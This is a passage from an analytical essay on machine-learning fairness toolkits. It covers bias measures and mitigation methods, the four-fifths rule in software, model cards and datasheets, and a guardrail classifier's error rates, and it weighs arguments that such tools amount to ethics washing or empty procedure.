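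Tests on real datasets suggest that closely related measures usually agree. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, found that the measures they tried fell into two main clusters, one for selection rates and one for error rates, and advised researchers to stop inventing new ones without good reason. But agreement within a cluster doesn't show which cluster a bank, for example, should prioritize. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports that different measures gave conflicting results on the same model and data, and that the results also changed with the cut-off. It proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index to quantify the inconsistency, which could alert an analyst to the risk of relying on one measure, but someone would still have to decide which measures matter most.

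### Changing the data, the training or the output

Some fairness libraries detect bias but do not reduce it. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) selected 13 libraries for study, seven of which do both. IBM's AI Fairness 360 had grown to more than 71 measures by 2022, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022). *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveyed 341 publications on methods for reducing bias. All of the methods adjust the training data, the training procedure, the model's output or a combination of these.

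Reweighting is a simple way to change the data. If the bank's training records had the same proportions as the example, 40 people in group B would have repaid and 60 would not. If repayment were unrelated to group, 50 would have repaid. The software gives each of the 40 who repaid a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each of the 60 who didn't a weight of 50/60, or 0.83. In group A, it lowers the weight of people who repaid and raises the weight of those who didn't. The model then learns from data in which both groups appear to repay equally often, though no individual record has changed. Other methods alter the records themselves, such as by adjusting income figures so that they no longer reveal which group someone belongs to.

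A library can also change what the training procedure rewards, which is normally only accuracy. Adversarial debiasing adds a second model that predicts each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and trains the first model to be accurate while making the group hard to predict. Another method penalizes predictions that depend on group. The analyst often has to set the penalty's weight, and so decides how much accuracy to give up.

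Some tools change a trained model's output without changing the model. Reject option classification, for instance, takes the applicants the model is least certain about, and tends to approve those from the disadvantaged group and refuse those from the other. The 12 extra approvals in the example are a change of this kind. Changing the output is convenient when the bank bought its model from someone else and can't retrain it. But it may also be the hardest change to defend legally, since two applicants with the same score can get different answers because of their race or sex.

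Before choosing a method, the analyst has already decided that the model should exist, which groups to compare and which measure to improve. IBM recommends AI Fairness 360 only for models that allocate something or assess risk, and only where the protected characteristics are well defined. A lending model checked for differences between men and women fits this description reasonably well, but a chatbot that gives better advice to some customers than to others doesn't.

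### How well the repair methods work

In a 2019 conference paper, Friedler and colleagues compared four methods that earlier researchers had mostly tested in different ways. They ran the methods, and ordinary models for comparison, on five datasets about income, credit, firefighter promotions and reoffending. They split each dataset at random ten times, each time training on two thirds of the records and testing on the rest.

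No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. Results for the same method and dataset also varied greatly between random splits of the data into training and test sets, so a bank that tested a method on a single split might adopt it because of luck. Friedler and colleagues recommended reporting results over several splits, which is easy to do and would also help an analyst working with her own data.

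Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a much bigger test in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They compared 17 methods, 15 of them through AI Fairness 360, on eight prediction tasks with seven types of model. They repeated each of the 938 resulting combinations 50 times and scored the results on 11 measures of performance, such as accuracy, and four of fairness.

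On average, the 17 methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases, significantly reduced performance in 53%, and made both worse in 25%. The success rate depended heavily on the fairness measure used. The gap in selection rates shrank in 59% of cases, the gap in true positive rates in 52%, and the gap in overall error rates in only 24%. Only seven methods improved fairness in more than half of cases.

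A method can score well on fairness by making a model useless. If a bank approves everyone, the selection rates are equal but the model no longer predicts anything. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues borrowed a technique that replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the most common answer and records how much fairness improves for each loss of performance. A repair method should improve fairness more than this baseline does for the same loss. Reweighting either did so or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs, the best result of any method. A method that adjusts the model's output did so in only 13%.

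The comparison also shows that an analyst shouldn't choose a method only by how often it improves fairness. Learning Fair Representation, which rewrites the data to hide group membership, improved fairness most often, in 71% of cases, but caused a large loss of performance in 89%. Reweighting caused a large loss in 10%. It still made both fairness and performance worse in 12% of runs, so the bank would need to test it on its own loan model first.

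These figures may not carry over to a bank. Six of the eight tasks came from three standard datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, which *BiMi Sheets* (2025), citing recent work, describes as unsuitable for benchmarking such methods. German Credit covers only 1,000 people. Friedler and colleagues also used all three. The finding that results vary with the data and the measure seems more reliable than any particular percentage, because two teams reached it with different methods and test designs.

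Average fairness figures also don't show who gained and who lost. In tests on images and text, other researchers had found "levelling down", in which a method closes a gap by making the model worse for everyone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on 44 tasks using tables of personal data and found something closer to a transfer from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one. Depending on the method, selection rates rose by a large amount for the disadvantaged group in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks and fell by a large amount for the advantaged group in 31.3% to 62.5%.

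The 2025 team then tried applying the best method only to the disadvantaged group. This kept most of the gain without the matching loss, and raised the overall selection rate by just 0.01 on average. In the lending example, the bank would approve more people in group B and leave decisions for group A unchanged. The team counted approval as a benefit, but a loan can leave the borrower worse off, as it probably would for seven of the bank's 12 extra borrowers.

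Some researchers have tried giving a language model a few chosen examples and asking it to make fair predictions from a table of data about people. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional fairness methods consistently did better than this approach on real datasets. It also found that testing on artificially balanced data can make a language model look fairer than it is.

Fairlearn, the library that Microsoft started, can calculate gaps between groups correctly and still miss problems with a model. *RISED* (2026), which proposes a rival way of evaluating medical models, ran version 0.13 of the library on one model. Fairlearn reported a gap of 0.086 in selection rates, and a gap of 0.031 between racial groups in how well the model ranked patients. The ranking gap was 0.059 when the researchers considered race, sex, age and insurance together. Fairlearn didn't check whether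 small changes in a patient's data or in the cut-off would change the decision. The researchers had an interest in finding weaknesses in Fairlearn that their own framework addresses, but they describe the two tools as complementary, and the tools broadly agreed on unequal treatment of groups.

### The four-fifths rule in software

A library's measures are often easier to use if they come with a threshold for passing, and many libraries took theirs from the four-fifths rule. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) examined seven fairness tools and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The exception was Fairlearn, whose documentation includes a warning about moving measures from one setting to another.

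"Disparate impact" is a legal term for a practice that appears neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. In 2015, computer scientists gave the same name to the ratio of two groups' selection rates, and AI Fairness 360 adopted it. Watkins and colleagues object that users may think they have carried out a legal test when they have only calculated a ratio.

As they describe US law, the four-fifths rule is a rough guide that regulators use in employment cases, and failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to whether a gap could be due to chance. An employer can then defend its practice as necessary to the business. In lending, a regulator may ask whether a less discriminatory model would have served the bank as well. Software can help search for such a model, but the four-fifths ratio alone can't show whether one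 exists.

The adjusted loan model shows how much the results of these tests can differ. With 100 people in each group, a gap of 12 percentage points would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so a court might find it unconvincing. With 1,000 people in each group and the same approval rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million times. The four-fifths rule gives the same result in both cases because the ratio is still 0.80.

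Translating the rule into code also changed it. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest rate, while the 2015 measure compares every other group with the majority, so the tests differ when a minority has the highest rate. The guidelines flag only ratios below 0.80, but the coded version also flags 0.80 itself, so the bank's adjusted model passes under the guidelines and fails under the code. The result also depends on whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals. Group B's approval rate is 0.80 times group A's, but its refusal rate is 1.30 times group A's, outside the band of 0.80 to 1.25 that some tools treat as fair.

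Aequitas, the University of Chicago's library, also applies that band to other measures, including false positive rates, although nothing in the hiring guidelines supports this. In the example, group B's precision after the extra approvals is 0.88 times group A's, so Aequitas would pass the model even though 27% of group B's borrowers default, compared with 17% of group A's.

Leaving the threshold out doesn't fully solve the problem. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, saw none, and took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360. They mostly criticize labels and defaults, and their criticism is strongest when a bank uses the ratio to claim it has complied with the law. A team that uses 80% only to decide which models to examine more closely runs much less risk.

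### Doubtful methods in official guidance

Some of these tools also appear in government efforts to guide the use of AI. In *Risky Analysis*, a review for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined more than 30 government and international efforts and classed 18 as AI governance tools, ranging from questionnaires to software. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised: fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule, and two methods for explaining predictions, SHAP and LIME.

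SHAP gives each input a number for how far it moved a particular prediction. In a model of Californian house prices, the age of nearby houses might contribute −0.22 and local income +0.92. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. An analyst using it on a loan model has to decide which inputs to treat as players. If income and postcode carry much of the same information, that decision can change the number each one gets.

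LIME makes many small random changes to an applicant's data, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. Because the changes are random, a second run can produce a different explanation for the same refusal. Both methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, so a customer who asks why the bank refused her may get a clear but incorrect explanation.

The review found only one tool that named the four-fifths rule. The other connections were through software. The US Government Accountability Office mentioned AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance, and Singapore's AI Verify included both that library and SHAP in its 2022 pilot. The review counted the OECD's catalogue as one tool, although 15 of its entries included methods that the review questioned.

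The figure of seven in 18 is limited as evidence because Kaye and Dixon didn't run the tools or look for anyone harmed by them, and they counted a passing mention the same as built-in software. The seven include the Monetary Authority of Singapore, even though it warns in one document that explanation methods may introduce bias. AI Fairness 360 also has dozens of measures unrelated to the four-fifths rule. The review does show that by late 2023 several public bodies were recommending corporate and academic tools with well-known weaknesses, often without explaining when to avoid them. It suggests that anyone who publishes such a tool should state the settings it suits, the results of any testing and who paid for it.

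### What checklists and documents leave to their users

A checklist avoids these calculation problems but leaves the measuring to its user. One question on Deon's list is whether the team has tested its model's results for fairness across the groups it affects, with unequal error rates as an example. The bank's analyst could truthfully tick the box after finding that precision is 0.83 in both groups. A colleague who compared selection rates instead would find that group B gets 40% fewer loans.

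The question leaves the analyst to choose the groups, the measure and the size of gap that matters. It also doesn't require any particular result, so a team that tested the model, found a serious problem and launched the model anyway could still tick the box. But the list could start a useful discussion if the analyst has to explain her tick to someone who knows about the alternatives.

A model card demands more. The original proposal has nine headings, and a card for the loan model might contain the following.

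| Heading | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, which version and what type of model |
| Intended use | Scoring applications for car loans, not mortgages |
| Factors | Sex, age and region, as characteristics that might affect results |
| Metrics | True positive rate and precision, at the cut-off the bank uses |
| Evaluation data | Past borrowers from 2023, and why the bank chose them |
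| Training data | Past borrowers from 2018 to 2022 |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group, and for combinations such as older women |
| Ethical considerations | The harm a wrongful refusal can do |
| Caveats and recommendations | No evidence about people whom the bank used to refuse |

The card makes selective reporting more visible, because a reader can see which groups and measures the bank chose. But if the bank lists precision and leaves out selection rates, the card will look complete even though it omits the example's largest gap. The bank also states under intended use that a mortgage department should not use the model, but this does not prevent the department from using it.

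Datasheets address an earlier stage. Gebru and colleagues group their questions under motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They advise dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. One question is whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if so, whether it is representative and how the creators checked. The bank's honest answer would be that its records cover only the people it lent to, not everyone who applied, which no fairness measure computed from those records would have revealed.

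Other questions cover who paid for the dataset, whether the people in it agreed to its use and can withdraw, and whether its creators kept the raw data. The creators decide which questions apply and may reword them. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet isn't meant to prove what a dataset contains. A reader who needs proof would have to inspect the data, which outsiders often can't do.

### How a guardrail model classifies a request

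A guardrail model classifies every message automatically. Suppose the bank has put Meta's Llama Guard in front of its customer chatbot, and a customer writes, "My father died last month. How do I get into his account?" The bank's software puts this message into a longer text with instructions and a description of each category of unsafe content. Llama Guard then continues the text with the word "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it adds a code for the category, such as criminal planning.

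The model produces that word by assigning a probability to each possible continuation, and the bank can use the probability as a score. Here the message might come from a grieving son or from a thief. If the bank blocks anything with a score above 0.3, it will stop more thieves but also block more grieving sons than if it sets the cut-off at 0.8. The bank also decides which categories to include and what to do after a warning. It could refuse to answer, pass the conversation to a member of staff, or just keep a record.

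The arithmetic of the loan model applies here too, with a much lower base rate. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages are harmful, and the filter catches 90 of them but also blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It will wrongly block 198 messages, more than two thirds of all those it blocks. A developer who knows only that the filter catches 90% of harmful messages could easily miss this. For the same reason, precision will probably be lowest for groups of customers who rarely send anything harmful.

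A guardrail model's test score depends on how the people who labelled the test messages defined harm. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard did much better on messages that Meta had labelled using its own categories than on ToxicChat, whose labellers used a different definition. The messages themselves may also explain some of the difference, since ToxicChat consists of real conversations. Either way, a bank with its own view of what its chatbot should refuse would learn more from testing the model on a few hundred of its customers' messages, labelled by people who know the business, than from the published scores.

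## The arguments that toolkits are ethics washing or mere procedure

Critics of corporate AI ethics make three main arguments that bear on toolkits: that voluntary ethics helps companies escape the law, that tools turn political disputes into design problems, and that following a procedure comes to count as acting responsibly, whatever the result. Most of these critics were writing about codes of principles, ethics boards or research funding and mentioned software only in passing, so it isn't obvious that their arguments hold for a fairness library or a model card.

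### Voluntary ethics as an escape from law

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that ethics had become the new form of industry self-regulation. His example was a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly emphasised how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for a scandal in which DeepMind received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner also argued that governments turn to ethics as an easy option when they are unable or unwilling to regulate.

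The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts who wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, accused companies of cultivating ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, as Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, extended the charge to toolkits in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), which lists Fairness Flow and AI Fairness 360 among companies' attempts to steer discussion away from legal restrictions and towards technical adjustments.

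Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Binding law would cost AI companies money or stop them selling some products.
2. Legislators who see companies taking ethics seriously are more willing to wait, or to settle for mild rules.
3. Companies know this, and display their ethics partly for that reason.
4. Voluntary ethics, toolkits included, therefore leaves the public with later or weaker law than it would otherwise have had.

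The people who build the tools can be sincere. Ochigame interviewed Cynthia Dwork, lead author of an influential 2012 paper on algorithmic fairness, and believed her intentions were honest. Dwork said her managers at Microsoft had encouraged the work because an advertising service "free of regulatory problems" would be good for business.

There is some direct evidence about motives. Joichi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, complained in a private message that the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies had founded in 2016, would "water down" objections to algorithms used in bail decisions. Ochigame also describes a 2019 meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though they claimed to have started with nobler intentions. Ochigame had tried and failed to persuade the lab to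 leave the Partnership, so the account isn't neutral, but it quotes written messages.

The EU guidelines are another case. Klöver and Fanta (2019), in *No red lines*, counted 26 representatives of companies and lobbying associations among the 52 experts in the group that drafted them, and four specialists in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They listed research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and covert AI systems. Industry members then had the term "red lines" removed from the text. Metzinger (2019) complained in slides for a European Parliament panel that nothing non-negotiable was left. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some unsuccessful drafts, shared his disappointment.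 Even so, Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

Christoph Lütge, who headed a Facebook-funded AI ethics centre in Munich, replied that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", whatever a company's motives. If he is right, the laws that followed are a better test of the argument than emails are.

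### The laws that followed

The clearest delay on record lasted only months. The EU's expert group also had to recommend legislation, and Klöver and Fanta report that this work stopped in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would be late. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and most of its rules took effect in August 2026, just over five years later. That wasn't slow by the standard of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which took more than six years from proposal to application. But the comparison leaves out the years before April 2021, when the Commission was still deciding what kind of law to propose and voluntary ethics was most likely to have made a difference.

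Banks will wait longer for the rules that affect them most. The AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and the requirements for these systems were originally due in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that received final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), moved the date to December 2027. One reason, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), was that the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the necessary technical standards. Supporters also cited simplification and competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendment merely bought time. Someone could accept these arguments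 about cost and readiness without believing that companies' own ethics tools are good enough.

Voluntary ethics guidelines shaped the Act, although Metzinger had warned that debating ethics would postpone or prevent law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* derived its requirements for high-risk systems from the 2019 guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out through a self-assessment checklist. The Commission considered a voluntary labelling scheme but preferred binding rules. The proposal also restored some of the red lines in a weaker form, banning certain kinds of social scoring, restricting police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requiring some systems to tell people they were dealing with AI. It didn't cover military uses.

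Ochigame's version of the argument fits the outcome better. Ochigame distinguishes between no law, moderate law that requires technical adjustments without much effect on profits, and restrictive law that limits or bans a technology. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. In 2019, for example, four American cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder state laws that would require tests for bias. Much of the AI Act is moderate in this sense. The Commission described the Act's requirements as already normal for many diligent companies. More than half of those who gave an opinion on enforcement, especially business associations, wanted companies to assess their own high-risk systems, with enforcement afterwards. Under the Act, a bank will generally be able to assess its own loan model. But legislators may have chosen moderate rules because they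 thought lending models were worth having, and the Act's text can't show which explanation is right.

Several US states have passed laws about the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. California's *SB 53*, from 2025, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can enforce. According to a California Assembly analysis, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the bill, two industry groups opposed it, and three more opposed it unless legislators amended it.

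Requirements for independent audits were harder to pass into law. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't. New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement, along with whistleblower protections and some of its fines (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The act takes effect in January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). But Illinois's July 2026 law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

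Ochigame would have predicted that both states would drop audits, but not the Illinois law. By this time, opponents of regulation also had less need to use ethics as a cover. Alston & Bird note that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump issued an order against burdensome state AI laws. These state laws are only a partial test of the argument about toolkits, because they grew out of companies' policies on catastrophic risk and don't require a bank to check its loan model for bias.

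A New York City law is closer to the toolkits of 2018 because it requires a measure that many fairness libraries compute. Since July 2023, employers that use automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly audit giving the ratio of each group's selection rate to the highest group's. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Employers decide whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke it.

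Toolkits have also become a way to comply with the law. Under SB 53, frontier developers that already disclose the required information in a model card or system card count as having complied, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). *Recital 89* of the AI Act (European Commission) encourages developers of free and open-source components to use model cards and datasheets. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to check whether they can reuse their existing documentation. Companies will often have to add to it. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) found that existing templates didn't both cover a system's whole life and meet the AI Act's requirements, and it provides new ones. *Compliance Cards* (2024) proposes documents similar to model cards that software can read to check whether a system complies.

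The claim that toolkits delayed law is weak on this evidence. Nobody has shown that a legislator changed position because a company released a fairness library. Voluntary ethics clearly supplied some of the law's content, and companies had a large part in writing that content, but nobody knows whether the law would have been stronger without voluntary ethics.

### A reply on behalf of ethics

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies have used the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation, but objects to the conclusion some people draw, that ethics itself is the problem. People who engage in what Bietti calls "ethics bashing" reduce moral philosophy to things like ethics boards and self-governance schemes, then dismiss it because those are shallow. They also treat philosophy as a rival to political organising. But anyone who says that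 a company ought to face stricter law is making a moral claim, and needs moral reasons to defend it.

This seems right, and it explains why critics of ethics washing need ethics. The argument supports toolkits less, because Bietti defends ethics as inquiry into what people should do, including which policies they should adopt. A fairness library addresses a much narrower question, and a checklist can discourage inquiry if its user thinks ticking a box settles the matter.

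### Political questions as design problems

Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, studied public statements of values from organisations including OpenAI and the Partnership on AI. They found that the statements mostly presented ethical problems as ones for experts to solve through better design, and rarely mentioned the options of not building a system or changing who controls it.

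The argument also applies to toolkits. A tool covers only some problems, mostly those that its intended user can measure and change. If teams then stop seeing anything else as an ethical problem, as Wong and colleagues feared, they no longer ask larger questions about power or about whether the system should exist. Engineers then settle political disputes without recognising them as political.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues, explains in more detail how this happens. It describes five traps computer scientists fall into when they isolate a model from its surroundings.

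- The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that produces the result. A bank may test its loan scores and forget that loan officers override them.
- The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting it doesn't suit, such as applying hiring standards to lending.
- The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. An applicant may think her refusal unfair because nobody would hear her appeal, even if error rates are equal.
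- The ripple effect trap is ignoring how a new system changes the people around it. Loan officers who receive a score may stop asking borrowers about their circumstances.
- The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer is technical. Poor borrowers might gain more from a cap on interest rates than from a fairer model.

Two of the five researchers who described the traps, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped create the 2015 disparate impact measure that AI Fairness 360 later included. The paper recommends that computer scientists study the social setting and consider whether a technical solution is appropriate before using such methods, but it doesn't recommend abandoning them.

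The first step of the argument is hard to dispute, since every tool leaves something out. The second is an empirical claim about what people do with a tool, which Greene and colleagues didn't test because they studied statements, not teams at work. A bank's analyst who measures error rates can still ask whether the bank should make the loans at all. She may be less likely to ask if the measurements take up her time, or if her manager takes a good result as permission to stop. A test would compare the questions that similar teams raise with and without the tool.

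Measurement can also make a political question harder to ignore. Campaigners against facial recognition, for example, cited error rates like those in *Gender Shades*. IDEO's cards show that a toolkit can at least prompt its users to ask whether to use AI. The abstraction traps are therefore better read as warnings about likely mistakes than as proof that every toolkit must make them.

A 2018 California bill, S.B. 10, shows both the danger of presenting a political question as technical and the limits of that danger. The bill would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that predicted which defendants were risky to release. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed using such algorithms at all, but the Partnership on AI drafted a statement on minimum requirements for using them responsibly, such as standards for data quality and statistical bias. One colleague objected that this would "validate"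 the algorithms by presenting the problem as technical. In response, the final statement acknowledged that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone. The issue remained political despite the technical framing, and California's voters rejected the law in a 2020 referendum after the bail industry campaigned against it.

### When procedure counts as compliance

Other criticism comes from research on organisations. American civil rights law banned discrimination without saying exactly what employers had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These became the normal signs of a law-abiding employer, whether or not they reduced discrimination. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society*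 (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, which encourages organisations to produce whatever auditors can easily check.

Applied to AI, their argument is that:

1. Law or public opinion tells companies to be fair, without defining fairness precisely.
2. Companies respond with things that outsiders can see, such as an office, a policy or a completed form.
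3. Outsiders can check the form much more easily than its effects, so they accept it as proof.
4. A company can therefore satisfy them without treating anyone better.

There is good evidence for this outside AI. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges became more inclined over time to accept an employer's procedures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) describes a 1990s study of America's thousand largest companies, which found that most had adopted inexpensive measures such as ethics codes but varied widely in how far they put them into practice. Scholars of organisations call this gap between policy and daily work decoupling.

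Other evidence suggests that some procedures do work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making a person or committee responsible for the result led to broader gains. Training also worked better in workplaces that had assigned this responsibility. A bank that wanted its fairness library to have an effect might likewise start by making a specific person responsible for the error rates.

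It is too early to know how far the AI Act will reward procedure. A company whose high-risk system meets an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The first such standard, published in October 2026, concerns an AI provider's quality management system, according to the European Parliament. That fits Power's argument, but the other standards are still in development, and some may demand more of the model itself. SB 53's rule on model cards is easier to defend, because a developer still has to disclose the required information and only avoids writing it out twice.

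Ethics offices raise the same problem as documents. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) calls an ethics office symbolic if it advertises ethical values without promoting them in practice. The paper's main example is an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 to help apply its AI principles. Its members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year and given advice that Google could ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of objections to its membership.

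Biddle and colleagues argue that an office is more than symbolic if, and only if, it has power. By their account, which they take from organisation theory, an office has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and does work so central that closing it would quickly disrupt everyone else's. They think such power requires pressure from customers, from government, or from people inside the firm whom it can't do without. Several companies have disbanded ethics teams without much apparent disruption, which suggests that those teams weren't central.

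The test is demanding, and Biddle and colleagues accept that a peripheral office might still persuade a few engineers to think about something they would have missed. Nor is power enough to make a company ethical. They describe offices that have power but are understaffed, enforce their rules only when convenient, or help to hide misconduct.

Their questions for outsiders to ask are more useful than the definition. They suggest asking whether projects need the office's approval, whether it has ever refused, what budget it has, who can dismiss its members, and whether former employees are free to criticise the company. Most of these questions are easy to adapt to toolkits. Facebook's Fairness Flow, for example, was still optional in 2021, so a product team could avoid a bad result by not running it.

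Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer such questions in good faith, and that outsiders have some reason to suspect ethics washing if it doesn't. They admit that this inference can fail, because lawyers may tell an honest company to stay silent and a dishonest company can write excellent answers. A record of a delayed launch would be better evidence than a company's answers or its silence.

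### What surgery suggests about checklists

People who defend checklists against the charge of empty procedure often point to surgery. Haynes and colleagues (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009) introduced a 19-item list in eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams used it to confirm the patient's identity, for example, and to check that they had given antibiotics before the first cut. The share of patients who died fell by almost half. Urbach and colleagues (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014) studied 101 hospitals in a province that had encouraged all its hospitals to use checklists, and found no significant improvement.

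| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Patients who died | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The Ontario study makes it very unlikely that the checklist halved deaths across the province, but it doesn't prove that the checklist was useless. Its estimate is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the later patients if the fall wasn't due to chance.

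The difference has several possible explanations. Neither study had a control group, so other changes in the eight hospitals may have contributed to their improvement. Ontario's patients were also less likely to die to begin with. In the four richer hospitals of the 2009 study, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. The eight hospitals had local leaders and trained their staff, while Ontario's hospitals were adopting the list around the time the province began requiring public reports on its use. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but the surgeon Lucian Leape, in an editorial published with the Ontario study, suspected that many teams weren't really using it. In a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% as departments adopted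 the list, which suggests that it can work (Haugen and colleagues, 2015, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*).

The comparison suggests that a promising pilot of an AI checklist is poor evidence of what will happen when a company or government makes it compulsory, and that completion rates don't reliably show whether anyone is following it. Practitioners have also worried that AI checklists will become box-ticking. These checklists start at a disadvantage too, because doctors already had good evidence that well-timed antibiotics prevent infections, whereas a question such as Deon's on fairness testing leaves the team to decide what to test and what to do about the result.

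The larger difference is that hospitals record how many patients die. Urbach and colleagues could find that the checklist had made little difference because they had Ontario's records of what happened to patients within 30 days of surgery. A bank doesn't know which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its staff could complete every checklist for years without helping borrowers, and nobody would have the data to tell.

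### Telling deception from weak effort

A company might publish an ineffective toolkit to mislead people, or because it tried to help and failed. Biddle and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition of ethics washing, which covers any company that signals a commitment to ethics and doesn't act in line with it. This definition suits outsiders, who can't know what a company intended. But intent matters to a regulator deciding whether to punish a company or help it, and to engineers deciding whether a tool is worth improving.

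Some of the evidence that critics cite is consistent with toolkits being either ethics washing or mere procedure. This includes the release of so many tools soon after the scandals of 2018, their low use and their small effects. The following observations would better distinguish the two explanations.

| Observation | More likely with deception | More likely with sincere but weak effort |
|---|---|---|
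| A test finds a serious problem just before a launch | The launch goes ahead and the published model card omits the result | Someone tries to delay the launch, and sometimes succeeds |
| The company learns that its tool changes nothing | It keeps advertising the tool | It revises the tool, withdraws it or publishes the finding |
| Legislators propose to require what the company says it already does | It lobbies against the proposal and cites its voluntary tools | It supports the proposal or objects to particular details |
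| Outsiders ask how often the tool has changed a product | It sends them marketing material | It gives a figure, even an embarrassing one |

None of these is conclusive alone. A company might oppose a badly drafted law for good reasons. People in a large company also have different intentions. The researchers who wrote a fairness library may have wanted to reduce discrimination while the company's lobbyists used it to argue against regulation, in which case both accounts of the library are true.

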